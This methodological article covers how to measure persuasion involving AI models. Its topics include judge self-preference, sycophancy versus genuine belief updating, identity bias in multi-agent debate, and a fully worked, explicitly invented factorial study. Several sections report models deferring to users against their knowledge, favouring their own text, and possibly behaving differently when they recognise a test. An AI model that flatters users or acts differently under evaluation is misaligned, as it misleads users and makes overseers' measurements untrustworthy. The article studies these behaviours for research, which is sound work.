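| Judge | o3-mini's statements | Grok 2's statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.0 | 88.5 | 6.5 |
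| Grok 2 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 5.0 |

o3-mini preferred its own statements by 6.5 points, but Grok 2 also preferred o3-mini's, by 5.0 points, so the first row alone can't show that o3-mini favoured its own work. If neither model favoured itself, the two gaps should be equal apart from chance. They differ by 1.5 points, an average preference of 0.75 points per model for its own text. That is small and, with only 50 statements from each model on this topic, could easily be due to chance.

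Telling a model that it wrote a text is a different manipulation. It lowered agreement for every model except o3-mini, where agreement rose slightly, but the pattern varied by topic. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% when it was told the statements were its own and about 95% when they were credited to any of the other three models.

All 4,800 texts came from AI models, so the experiment can't show whether AI scorers prefer machine-written text to human text. Researchers comparing AI and human persuaders need to know this. Choosing a scorer from a different developer than the persuader reduces the risk of self-preference, but the scorer might still favour the fluent, orderly prose that both models write. The safest arrangement is to give an AI scorer only the recipients' own words, and to have blinded people score a sample from each arm that is large enough to detect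 whether the model's scores are biased towards one arm.

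## Testing whether a machine's belief was changed

When the one being persuaded is an AI model, researchers have to decide what to count as its belief, since they can't assume that it holds convictions as a person does. They can look at its stated answer, the probability it gives that answer, how consistent its answers are when the question is reworded, the choices it makes, or the activity inside its network. Persuasion can change any one of these without changing the others.

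Suppose a model says a cough medicine is safe for small children, reads an argument against this, and then says the medicine is dangerous. Its stated answer has changed, but it may go back to its first answer when someone else asks. A change can also be missing from the model's reply. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) note in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* that a model may reject an argument in its reply while its answer to a plain yes-or-no question shifts.

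Probabilities can reveal changes that answers miss. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and scores every candidate for the next one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, turned these scores into a confidence between 0 and 1. For a question with two options, a and b:

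Confidence in a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of a − score of b) / τ))

The number τ adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy. For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, it was 3.3. If the two scores differ by 4, confidence in a is 0.77. If an argument cuts the difference to 1, confidence falls to 0.58. Because a is still the likelier answer, counting only reversed answers would show no effect. When a provider doesn't reveal the scores, researchers can estimate confidence by asking many copies the same question and counting the answers.

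Rewording the question shows whether an answer depends on the claim or on the phrasing. A model that says yes to both "Is this medicine safe for children?" and "Is this medicine dangerous for children?" is agreeing with whatever the question suggests. Researchers can also ask for something that depends on the belief, such as a list of supplies for a nursery's first-aid cupboard. The list can still mislead, because a model may leave the medicine out as a general precaution while still rating it as safe.

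Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a study that located deference to users in the network's late layers, where agreement overrode facts the model had learned. If that is right, a measurement from the earlier layers could show the old belief while the answer expresses the new one. But a pattern of activity can predict an answer without causing it, so researchers need to alter the pattern and see whether the answer changes.

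### Changes that outlast the conversation

A conversation does not change a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An argument affects the model only while it is in the text the model is responding to. The effect is gone in a new conversation, however convincing the argument was, so a follow-up like the ones used with people would show no lasting effect.

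A change can last if the system saves notes and loads them into later conversations. Researchers can test for this by asking the same questions in new conversations with and without the saved notes. They should also read the notes to see whether they record the user's belief ("the user thinks this medicine is dangerous") or a claim about the medicine itself ("this medicine is dangerous").

Training can also make a change permanent. Researchers could train one copy of a model on persuasive transcripts and another on neutral ones, then question both in new conversations with wording that appears in neither set. Huang and colleagues trained six models on 400 examples each to resist persuasion. This changed how the models respond to arguments in general, not their position on one topic. After training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini kept its answer in 98.6% of cases, up from 60.1%. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B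 barely improved, from 13.1% to 13.7%.

Just instructing GPT-4o-mini to keep its correct answers raised its figure to 95.0%. Changing a model's instructions can therefore look almost the same in a test as changing its weights, and researchers have to remove the instructions to tell the two apart.

### What identical copies allow

Researchers can save a conversation with a model just before the persuasive message and continue it in two identical copies. One copy receives the argument, and the other receives a neutral message of similar length. The copies differ only in the message and in the randomness with which models choose words, whereas random assignment makes groups of people similar on average. If a company hosts the model, researchers should record its version and run both conditions over the same period, in case the company updates it.

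Copies also prevent the first rating from influencing the second, as it might with a person. Researchers can question a copy, record its answer and discard the copy, leaving the original with no trace of the question. Huang and colleagues did this after every persuasive message by keeping their yes-or-no question out of the conversation's history.

The most useful comparison for a blinded study is between copies of a model that read the same argument under different persuaders' names. A person who thinks she is talking to a machine writes differently, which changes the replies she gets. With a model, researchers can replay a recorded conversation word for word and change only the persuader's name. The model's own earlier replies also stay fixed, so the replay measures the name's effect on the final answer but not any effect the name would have had on the discussion.

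Researchers can easily ask a model the same question a thousand times, but they learn little about other questions by doing so. Suppose a label's effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, and each answer is yes or no with roughly equal probability. With 50 questions and 100 runs per arm on each, the standard error of the average effect is √[(20² + 2 × 50² / 100) / 50] = 3.0 percentage points. Ten times as many runs per question reduce it only to 2.8. Spreading the original number of runs over 200 questions, with 25 per arm on each, reduces it to 1.7.

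A model is not a substitute for human recipients. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, reports that models prompted to play people fail to reproduce how human beliefs change during a conversation.

### Hiding a model's own earlier answer

Kumaran and colleagues used copies of a model to record its first answer and then hide that answer from it, which is impossible with people. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It was then told another model's answer and how accurate that model was. The researchers invented this other model, so they could choose its answers and assign it an accuracy from 50% to 100%. The prompt included Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

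Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser agreed or gave no answer. Part of the 32.5% is ordinary variation, because a model that can't see its first answer is partly answering the question again. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of being told "this is yours". Showing some copies of Gemma the same answer, but labelled as another model's, would separate the two.

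Because the adviser's accuracy was known, the researchers could calculate how far the advice should have moved the model. Suppose it has a confidence of 0.80 in b, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time answers a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should become:

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63

The model should still answer b. If its confidence in b falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the drop is about 2.4 times as large as the 0.17 the advice justified. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice, which the rule does not justify.

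A departure from Bayes' rule does not prove that a model is just being agreeable. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), all models deviated from the rule even when instructed to follow it. When asked, large models could also imitate deliberately biased ways of updating, so a humanlike pattern of changing answers is weak evidence that the answers reflect a belief.

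### Conformity, obstinacy and the Identity Bias Coefficient

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model (the agents) answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied how much an agent's second answer depends on being told which of the first answers was its own. They ran debates among five agents, each of which saw the answer and reasoning of one other agent, its peer. They looked only at cases where the two disagreed and defined two measures:

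- Conformity = the share of disagreements after which the agent gives its peer's earlier answer
- Obstinacy = the share of disagreements after which the agent repeats its own earlier answer

The two need not add up to 1, because an agent can switch to a third answer. A large gap between them doesn't show bias, since the peer may simply have had the more plausible answer. To separate these explanations, Choi and colleagues gave each possible answer a belief weight, b. An agent chooses an answer with a probability equal to that answer's weight divided by the total. When the agent reads the two earlier answers, its own answer gains an extra weight w(own) and its peer's gains w(peer). If T is the new total of all the weights, then:

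- Conformity = [b(peer) + w(peer)] / T
- Obstinacy = [b(own) + w(own)] / T
- Gap = [b(peer) − b(own)] / T + [w(peer) − w(own)] / T

The first part of the gap is the belief term, which depends on how plausible the agent found each answer beforehand. The second is the identity term, which depends on whose answer it was. If anonymisation removes the words that mark one answer as the agent's own, the agent has no reason to weight them differently, so w(peer) = w(own) and the identity term disappears. Subtracting the anonymised gap from the labelled gap leaves only the identity term, which Choi and colleagues call the Identity Bias Coefficient:

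Identity Bias Coefficient = labelled gap − anonymised gap = [w(peer) − w(own)] / T

In an invented example, an agent's own answer has a belief weight of 3, its peer's has 2, and all other answers together have 1. When labels show whose answer is whose, the agent adds 1 to its own answer and 5 to its peer's, so the total weight T is 12. Conformity is 7/12, obstinacy is 4/12, and the gap is 0.25. Without labels, the agent adds 3 to each, so T is still 12. Conformity is 5/12, obstinacy is 6/12, and the gap is −0.08. The coefficient is the difference between the two gaps, 0.25 − (−0.08) = 0.33, which equals (5 − 1) / 12. The agent had considered its own answer more plausible and gave it up mainly because the other answer came from a peer.

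Choi and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized models on four sets of questions. These are some of their results:

| Model and questions | Labelled gap | Anonymised gap | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, medicine | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen-7B, completing a passage | 0.507 | −0.032 | 0.539 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, school mathematics | 0.190 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | −0.302 | −0.157 | −0.145 |

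The medical questions are the professional medicine part of MMLU, a widely used test for language models. With labels, Qwen-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, 18 had a positive coefficient, meaning that labels shifted the results toward the peer. Both negative coefficients came from Mistral.

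The labels also made agents' changes to their answers less accurate. When the researchers removed the labels from Qwen-32B's medical debates, the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which they gave up a wrong answer for a right one fell by only 14.9%.

Confidence intervals would make the results easier to judge. The gap has the same form as Bang's index, so the same formula gives its standard error, with conformity and obstinacy replacing the shares of right and wrong guesses. If Qwen-32B had 200 disagreements in each condition, the standard errors would be 0.056 and 0.071, and the coefficient's 95% interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.76. An accurate interval would be somewhat wider, because several agents answer each question and their answers are related.

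### What the coefficient takes for granted

The subtraction works only if the belief term is the same in both conditions. Generating new first answers for the anonymised debates would produce different disagreements. Researchers can avoid this by saving the first answers and showing the same pairs with and without labels.

The total weight T must also be the same with and without labels. If anonymisation in the invented example had made the agent add 1 to each answer instead of 3, T would be 8 and the anonymised gap would be −1/8. The coefficient would therefore be 0.375, even though the identity term under the labels would still be 0.333.

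In most of these debates, neither assumption should matter on average. All five agents are copies of one model, and the anonymised prompt shows the two answers in random order. The more convincing answer will be the agent's own about half the time, so the expected anonymised gap is zero whatever the weights are. The labelled gap alone therefore estimates the label's effect, and subtracting the anonymised gap mostly adds noise. The subtraction is more useful when the agents are different models, because one may reliably produce better answers than another, but the assumptions also matter in that case.

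A third assumption is that an agent can't recognise its own answer by its style. This is safe when all the agents write alike, but when two different models debate, one of the two texts may be more familiar to a model than the other. The weights would then remain unequal after anonymisation, and the coefficient would understate the bias.

The prompts differ in more than their labels, which creates two further problems. The labelled prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and its peer's second, while the anonymised prompt randomises the order, so a preference for whatever the model read last would raise the coefficient. Both prompts end by telling the model to "Consider these agents' opinions to provide an updated response". "These agents" covers both answers in the anonymised prompt but most naturally means the other agent in the labelled one, so there the model may be following an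 instruction to take its peer's view into account. Qwen-32B's coefficient is probably too large for these flaws to explain fully, but they could account for many of the small ones.

A better test would use the anonymised layout in every condition, randomise the order of the answers, and add one line identifying which answer is the agent's own. That line should be false in some runs, so that the real author and the stated author vary independently, as in the 2×2 design for human recipients. The style of the answers would then be the model's only clue to whether the line is true.

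Hiding identities also removes information that may deserve weight, such as a peer's expertise. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving agents roles. Removing the labels reduced how often Qwen-7B agents adopted the answers of a "Doctor" from 52.2% to 34.8%, and those of an "Assistant" from 64.3% to 42.9%. Both rates fell by a third, which the researchers take as a sign that anonymisation does not particularly suppress deference to experts. However, the percentages could come from as few as 23 and 14 disagreements, respectively, and the two roles were about equally accurate, so the agents had no good reason to prefer the doctor.

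### Groups that divide along false labels

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put false labels on agents built from different models. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five model families, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In one game the group had to elect a leader with three-quarters of the votes, and in the other it had to agree on whom to remove. Each round, every agent voted and sent a short message to two others of its choice. Each group's agents won or lost together, so no agent gained by siding with its own family.

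Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true ones, and others saw names shuffled so that every agent had a false one. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes. They scored how well the clusters matched the families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| What agents saw | Families used for the comparison | Electing a leader | Removing members |
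|---|---|---|---|
| No family names | True | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True names | True | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| False names | Announced | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| False names | True | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

The groups split along whatever names the researchers announced. In the last row, only two results met the researchers' standard for a real split, and both came from groups with families of four, three and two agents. With those family sizes, shuffling the names so that each is false means giving all members of one family the same false name, so the true and announced families overlap. Colour names, such as teal and coral, also divided the groups, so the reputation of particular models can't fully explain the splits.

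Labels also made the groups less effective. Electing a leader took about 40% more rounds when agents saw true family names. In a version where the elected leader's answer to a hard science question became the group's answer, labelled groups were right about a tenth less often.

However, these are votes, and an agent can vote with the other teal agents without believing anything about them. When a group needs to agree and has no other basis for choosing, a shared colour is an obvious way to coordinate. The science questions had right answers, but labelled groups may have done worse on them because they elected worse leaders. To find out whether labels changed beliefs, researchers could copy each agent after every round and question the copy about the science problem outside the game.

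Each agent also learned a family name for itself, so the experiment can't show whether agents were responding to what they had read about their peers or about themselves. Researchers could separate these effects by labelling only the peers in some groups.

### How firmly models hold their stated answers

Huang and colleagues measured how well models' stated answers hold up under sustained argument. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, choosing ones that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o then wrote messages in favour of the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Six older or smaller models each read up to four of these messages.

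GPT-4o-mini kept its answer in 71.7% of cases on average, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, in only 3.5%. Larger models did not always keep their answers more often. A version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters did so in 49.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for a version with 72 billion.

Attributing the messages to an authority had inconsistent effects. On general-knowledge questions, the share of answers that Llama 3.3-70B kept fell from 45.3% to 31.6%, while Mistral's share rose from 8.9% to 27.4%. The effect of a source label in one model may therefore reverse in another.

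Asking for a confidence rating along with the answer also changed the results, making answers less stable in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and topic. GPT-4o-mini kept 88.2% of its answers about hate speech without confidence ratings and 62.4% with them. Researchers should therefore ask for confidence only in copies that they then discard.

The design has no neutral conversation, so it can't show how many answers would have changed after four messages about something else. Huang and colleagues argue that their separate yes-or-no question captures actual shifts in belief. The question avoids mistaking a polite reply for a changed belief, but the copy that answers it has just read the same arguments from the same user, so its yes or no could still be the answer the user seems to want.

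### Anonymised text that reveals too much or too little

A model may still work out whose text it is reading after the name is removed. In finance, researchers hide company names so that a model can't draw on what it already knows about a firm. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Lopez-Lira and colleagues that masked texts often remain identifiable, because models reconstruct names and dates from the context. In a debate between models, a model might recognize a participant from a phrase like "as I said earlier", a habit of numbering every step, or an argument that only that participant had made.

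Researchers can show the anonymised texts to a separate copy of the recipient, ask who wrote each one, and apply the blinding indices to its guesses. A model may respond to a familiar style without being able to name its source, so guesses alone are not enough to test the blinding. Del Giudice and colleagues also calculated how predictable each agent's messages were to the models that read them. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, whatever name they carried. Models could therefore in principle have used style to tell families apart, but the groups without names did not split by family.

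Anonymisation can also remove part of the argument. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate whether the companies' credit ratings would be cut. Its estimates were less accurate when the transcripts were anonymised, even for calls held after its training data ended, whose outcomes it could not have remembered. A plan to lay off 10,000 people might signal distress at a failing shop chain but discipline at a profitable technology firm, and the anonymised sentence is the same for both. About 41% of the loss in accuracy came from the model no longer citing the same evidence, and the rest came from it interpreting the same passage differently.

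How much masking lowers a model's scores depends on the task and the masking method. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on original and masked versions of 6,210 questions. Scores fell by 0.22 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the models had to find answers in supplied documents, but no model did worse on a test of common misconceptions. Using consistent placeholders, so that London is replaced with the same code every time, preserved more of the models' performance than blanking out every name. Telling the model that the text was anonymised did not help.

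In a persuasion experiment, researchers should remove only details that identify the author and keep the names and numbers in the argument. They should use the same anonymised text in every arm and add the author's name on a separate line where the design calls for it. Every arm then loses the same information, so the difference between arms is due to the name. Comparing an original text with an anonymised one would mix the effect of the name with the effect of the lost information.

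### Updating or going along

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether models adopt a user's false claim to please the user. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each prompt combined an exam question that the model normally answered correctly with a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The researchers varied whether the claim came from the user, an unnamed third party, or a more credible source such as an expert or a lookup tool.

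Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and sources with higher stated accuracy had more influence. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. But the same unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from the third party.

Shapira and colleagues then told some copies that the user would see their answer and others that only an independent grader would. The false claim had about as much influence in both cases. If the models had been trying to please the user, it should have had less influence when the user would not see the answer. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer, because the result would mean little if they had not.

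The test is a good one, but its result does not settle whether the copies were responding to evidence. Both groups also learned that their score depended only on being correct, which may have reduced any tendency to please in both. Training may also have left models with a habit of agreeing regardless of who is watching, and a model with that habit would pass this test without responding to evidence.

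A model that sticks to its answer isn't necessarily showing good judgement. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the model had been wrong and the source was right on half of the questions. Instructions meant to reduce deference to users also made models less responsive to credible sources.

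Deference and justified updating seem to depend on some of the same weights inside the network. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference in open models, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which reports studies of eight models, likewise treats yielding and resisting as two results of one process. An internal measurement may therefore be unable to separate justified updating from deference.

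Models may also answer differently when they recognise a test. An exam question followed by a remark that an expert prefers option C does not look much like an ordinary request, and Shapira and colleagues told their models outright that they would be scored. Comparing copies removes the effect of recognition only if it is the same in both arms, and it may not be, because the persuasive message itself can reveal the test. Researchers can place the same argument in an ordinary task, for instance on a web page the model reads while preparing the nursery's list of supplies, and randomly assign copies to the exam or the task.

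A model may change its answer because the argument convinced it, because it trusts the source, or only to go along with the user. Several tests together can distinguish these cases. In the first two, the model has updated on some kind of evidence, though trust in a source can be misplaced.

| Test | Convinced by the argument | Trusts the source | Goes along with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the source's name and keep the argument | Change remains | Change shrinks | Change remains if the user still backs the claim |
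| Keep the name and replace the argument with a bare claim | Change shrinks | Change remains | Change remains |
| Reveal that the source is often wrong | Change remains | Change shrinks | Change remains if the user still backs the claim |
| Say that the user will not see the answer | Change remains | Change remains | Change shrinks, unless agreeing is a habit |
| Ask about a consequence that nobody has mentioned | Answer changes to match | Answer changes to match | Answer stays as it was |

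The last test is the hardest for a model to pass just by agreeing, because it has no stated opinion to agree with. Researchers could have one copy of the model read an argument that the cough medicine is dangerous for small children, then ask it how a nursery should respond when a parent sends a bottle of it in a child's bag. They should ask the same question of a copy that never read the argument, since a cautious model might advise against giving the medicine anyway.

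## A complete study worked through with numbers

Suppose a research group wants to know whether an AI system persuades people better than trained humans do, and whether telling recipients that the persuader is an AI makes a difference. The study and its data are invented, but the figures credited to named works are real.

### The plan

Each recipient takes part once. She rates her agreement with one of ten policy stances, chats by text for about ten minutes with a persuader who argues for the stance, and rates it again. The persuader is either an AI model or one of 21 professional canvassers, and is labeled "AI" or "human" regardless of which it is, making four arms. In a fifth arm, the active control, the AI chats about a non-political topic and is labeled "AI" half the time and "human" the other half.

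The researchers let the canvassers insert prepared passages, and the researchers tell every recipient that partners may do this, so that long replies are believable under either label. The software delays the AI's replies to match the canvassers' pace in a pilot but does not change their length.

The server draws each recipient's arm only once a canvasser is free. Every canvasser meets recipients under both labels.

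| Role | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The label, the topic, and a warning that some information may be false until the debriefing | The persuader's real identity, the study's hypothesis |
| Canvasser | The stance to argue for, a bonus for persuading | The label |
| AI persuader | The stance and the recipient's messages | The label |
| Support staff | A participant number | The arm |
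| Scorers | Recipients' written answers, shuffled | The arm, and which answer came first |
| Analyst | Arms under coded names, shuffled among recipients | The true codes, until the analysis is written and stored |

The primary outcome is the final rating, which is the average answer to three questions on a 0–100 scale. The three secondary outcomes are a short written answer, collected before and after the chat and scored blind; the share of a real £1 bonus that the recipient gives to a group campaigning for the policy; and the same rating a month later. After the bonus decision, recipients say what they think the partner was trying to do, what the study is about, and whether the partner was a human or an AI. The researchers correct false claims the same day and reveal the partner's identity after the one-month follow-up.

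They also register the analysis before collecting data. A factorial trial assigns each participant on two or more factors at once, so its arms can be compared in several ways. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to state which groups form the main comparisons. An analysis "at the margins" compares everyone who met the AI with everyone who met a canvasser, whatever the label. An analysis "inside the table" compares single arms, which is less precise but remains valid if the label matters more for one persuader than for the other.

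The main comparison for author averages over both labels, and the main comparison for label averages over both authors. Half the labels in these averages are false, a situation few people outside a laboratory will ever be in. In *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?*, White, Szubert and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about medicine, where doctors rarely want an effect averaged over patients who do and don't take a second drug. The plan therefore adds a comparison between two cells of the table, the AI labelled as an AI and the canvassers labelled as human.

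The model predicts the final rating from the first rating, the policy, the persuader, the label and their interaction. Recipients who doubt their label stay in the analysis.

### How many recipients the study needs

The number of recipients depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, here 3 points, and on how much ratings vary. Assume that final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for the first rating. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point effect):

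Recipients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 3² = 698

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each main comparison divides the four arms into two groups, so the study needs 1,396 people, or 349 per arm. Both comparisons use all 1,396 people, whereas two separate experiments would need twice as many in total.

The assumed standard deviation strongly affects the required sample size because the formula squares it. The interval that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report for their label implies a standard deviation of about 19.5, and the one from Gallegos and colleagues implies about 15. The study would need 785 people at 15 and 2,181 at 25, so researchers should estimate the standard deviation in a pilot.

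An interaction is much harder to detect. Suppose the AI label costs the AI 3 points and costs the canvassers nothing. The interaction is then 3 points, and its estimate contains the random error of all four arms' averages:

Recipients per arm = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 3² = 1,396

That makes about 5,600 people, four times as many as for a main effect of the same size. Interactions are also often smaller than main effects, as *Design of a randomized controlled trial of physical training and cancer (Phys-Can)* notes in its sample calculation. Detecting an interaction of 1.5 points would take more than 22,000 people. The required sample also depends on the interaction's shape, which *In Search of the Lost Interaction* says many psychologists may overlook. If the AI label reduced the AI's effect by 3 points but increased the canvassers' effect by 3, the interaction would be 6 points, and 1,400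 people would be enough.

Kahan and colleagues advise researchers to choose between testing main effects and testing an interaction, because a trial sized for main effects can't also test an interaction well. This study is sized for the main effects and will report the interaction only as an estimate with its interval.

Running two main tests at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false positive to nearly 10%. White and colleagues think the level doesn't need adjusting when the tests answer different scientific questions, though they note that others disagree. Testing each at 2.5% would require a 21% larger sample. The researchers plan to keep the 5% level because they will report both results whatever they are.

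### Why 21 canvassers are fewer than they seem

So far the calculation has treated every conversation as independent, but people who talk to a better canvasser tend to shift more. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* (Flight, Allison and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in treatments whose results depend on a health professional's skill, training or enthusiasm. Fifty conversations with one canvasser therefore provide less information about canvassers in general than one conversation with each of fifty canvassers.

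The within-persuader correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between persuaders. If each persuader holds m conversations, clustering multiplies the variance of the human group's average by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each canvasser holds 50 conversations and the correlation is 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so 1,000 conversations give about as much information as 505 independent ones. The factor for the AI group is 1. The average across the two groups is (1 + 1.98) / 2 = 1.49, which raises the requirement from 698 to 1,040 per group, or 2,080 people across the four arms. The 1,040 human conversations require 21 canvassers.

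Hiring more canvassers is better than asking each one to do more. If each canvasser held 20 conversations, the factor would fall to 1.38, and 42 canvassers and 1,662 recipients would give the same power. With only six canvassers, power could never exceed 74%, however many conversations each held, because the estimate of canvassers' skill in general would still be based on only six people.

Uneven caseloads increase the factor further. *Randomised controlled trial of a psychotherapeutic intervention to improve quality of life*, the plan for a trial of therapy for people who self-harm, assumes a correlation of 0.05 and an average of 11 patients with follow-up data per therapist. Equal caseloads would give a factor of 1.5, but the planners used 1.56 because caseloads would vary.

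A correlation of 0.02 may be too cautious for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true effects of persuaders in the same class had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, this gives a correlation of 0.7² / 20², or about 0.001. At that correlation, the variance would rise by only 6% with their 19 canvassers, who held about 51 attitude conversations each. A correlation of 0.02 would mean that canvassers' effects had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Assuming 0.02 is still sensible for a new group of persuaders, because researchers who wrongly assume 0.001 can't easily recruit more canvassers afterwards.

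The analysis also has to allow for the clustering. If the correlation is 0.02 and the analyst ignores it, the chance of a false positive in the author comparison rises from 5% to about 11%. Candlish, Teare and colleagues (2018), in *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials with clustering in one arm only. They generally recommend a model that gives each cluster in that arm its own average and lets the amount of variation differ between the arms. No model they tried worked well with three to six small clusters and a low correlation. In an earlier simulation they summarise, the recommendation was at least eight clusters and preferably 16.

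Differences in skill between canvassers mostly do not affect the label comparison. Every canvasser works under both labels, so a good canvasser raises both averages and the effect cancels. *Obsessive Compulsive Treatment Efficacy Trial (OCTET)* similarly had the same therapists supervise both of the self-help treatments it compared. If each canvasser had worked under only one label, differences in skill would have added to the error in the label effect.

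A single AI model adds no clustering to the calculation, but it is a sample of one, so the result applies only to that model with those instructions.

The study therefore needs 520 people in each of the four arms. Another 260 in the control arm are enough to detect a persuasion effect of 4 to 5 points in any single arm. The total is 2,340 people, so the researchers have to enrol about 2,460 to allow for 5% dropout. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as time and money allowed instead of doing such a calculation, and aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders.

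### Showing that a label makes little difference

If the label comparison is not significant, the researchers can't conclude that the label has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

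Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is smaller than a margin they set in advance. With a margin of 3 points, they run two one-sided tests, one against an effect of −3 or lower and one against an effect of +3 or higher. If they reject both, they conclude that the true effect lies between −3 and +3. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

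Combined with the ordinary test, there are four possible outcomes:

- The effect is not significant and lies within the margin, so any effect is too small to matter.
- The effect is significant and not shown to lie within the margin, so the label has an effect that may be large enough to matter.
- The effect is significant but lies within the margin, so it is real but too small to matter.
- The effect is neither significant nor shown to lie within the margin, so the study has not settled the question.

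Lakens gives a formula for the sample. If the true difference is zero:

Recipients per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × 20² / 3² ≈ 760

The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the study can fail if the estimate is either too high or too low. With 1,040 per group, the study has a 92% chance of passing if the label has no effect, but only a 74% chance if the true effect is 1 point.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better when the difference reaches 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. Nobody has established a comparable threshold for political attitudes. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better reason use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, but that margin reflects their resources rather than how large an effect matters. A margin of three points is also generous, because if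 the AI moves people by 9 points, a label could remove a third of its effect and still pass. A margin of 1.5 points would be more convincing but need about 3,050 people per group.

The result can also depend on which participants are included. Gallegos and colleagues reported no equivalence test, but they planned their sample to detect a gap of 3 points, so that margin is reasonable to try. Their figures give a 90% interval of about −2.6 to 0.5 for the AI label against the human one, which passes. When they excluded people who disbelieved their label, their figures give an interval of about −3.4 to −0.2, which fails because it extends past −3. Researchers who choose the margin or the exclusions after seeing the data can get the result they want.

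### The invented results

| Real persuader | Label | Average shift | Said the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 10.6 | 96% |
| AI | Human | 11.4 | 40% |
| Canvasser | AI | 6.0 | 84% |
| Canvasser | Human | 7.2 | 20% |
| AI, neutral topic | Half each | 1.0 | 67% |

The author effect is the average of 10.6 − 6.0 and 11.4 − 7.2, or 4.4 points. Its 95% interval, after allowing for clustering, is 2.3 to 6.5, so the AI was more persuasive than the canvassers. When both were honestly labelled, the AI's lead was 10.6 − 7.2 = 3.4 points (0.7 to 6.1).

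The label effect is the average of 10.6 − 11.4 and 6.0 − 7.2, or −1.0 point. Its 90% interval, −2.4 to 0.4, lies within the 3-point margin, so the label changed persuasion by less than 3 points. The interaction is 0.4 points (95% interval −3.0 to 3.8), so the label may still matter more for one kind of persuader.

The researchers can say less about the effect of recipients' beliefs. Of the people who saw the AI label, 90% thought the partner was an AI, compared with 30% of those who saw the human label, so the label changed the believed source for 60% of recipients. Dividing the label's effect by this share corrects for disbelieved labels. The estimated effect of believing that the partner is an AI is then −1.0 / 0.60 = −1.7 points, with a 90% interval of about −4.1 to 0.7. Because that interval extends beyond the margin, the study has not shown that the belief makes little difference, although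 it has shown this for the label. Showing it for the belief would take about 2.8 times as many people (1 / 0.60²).

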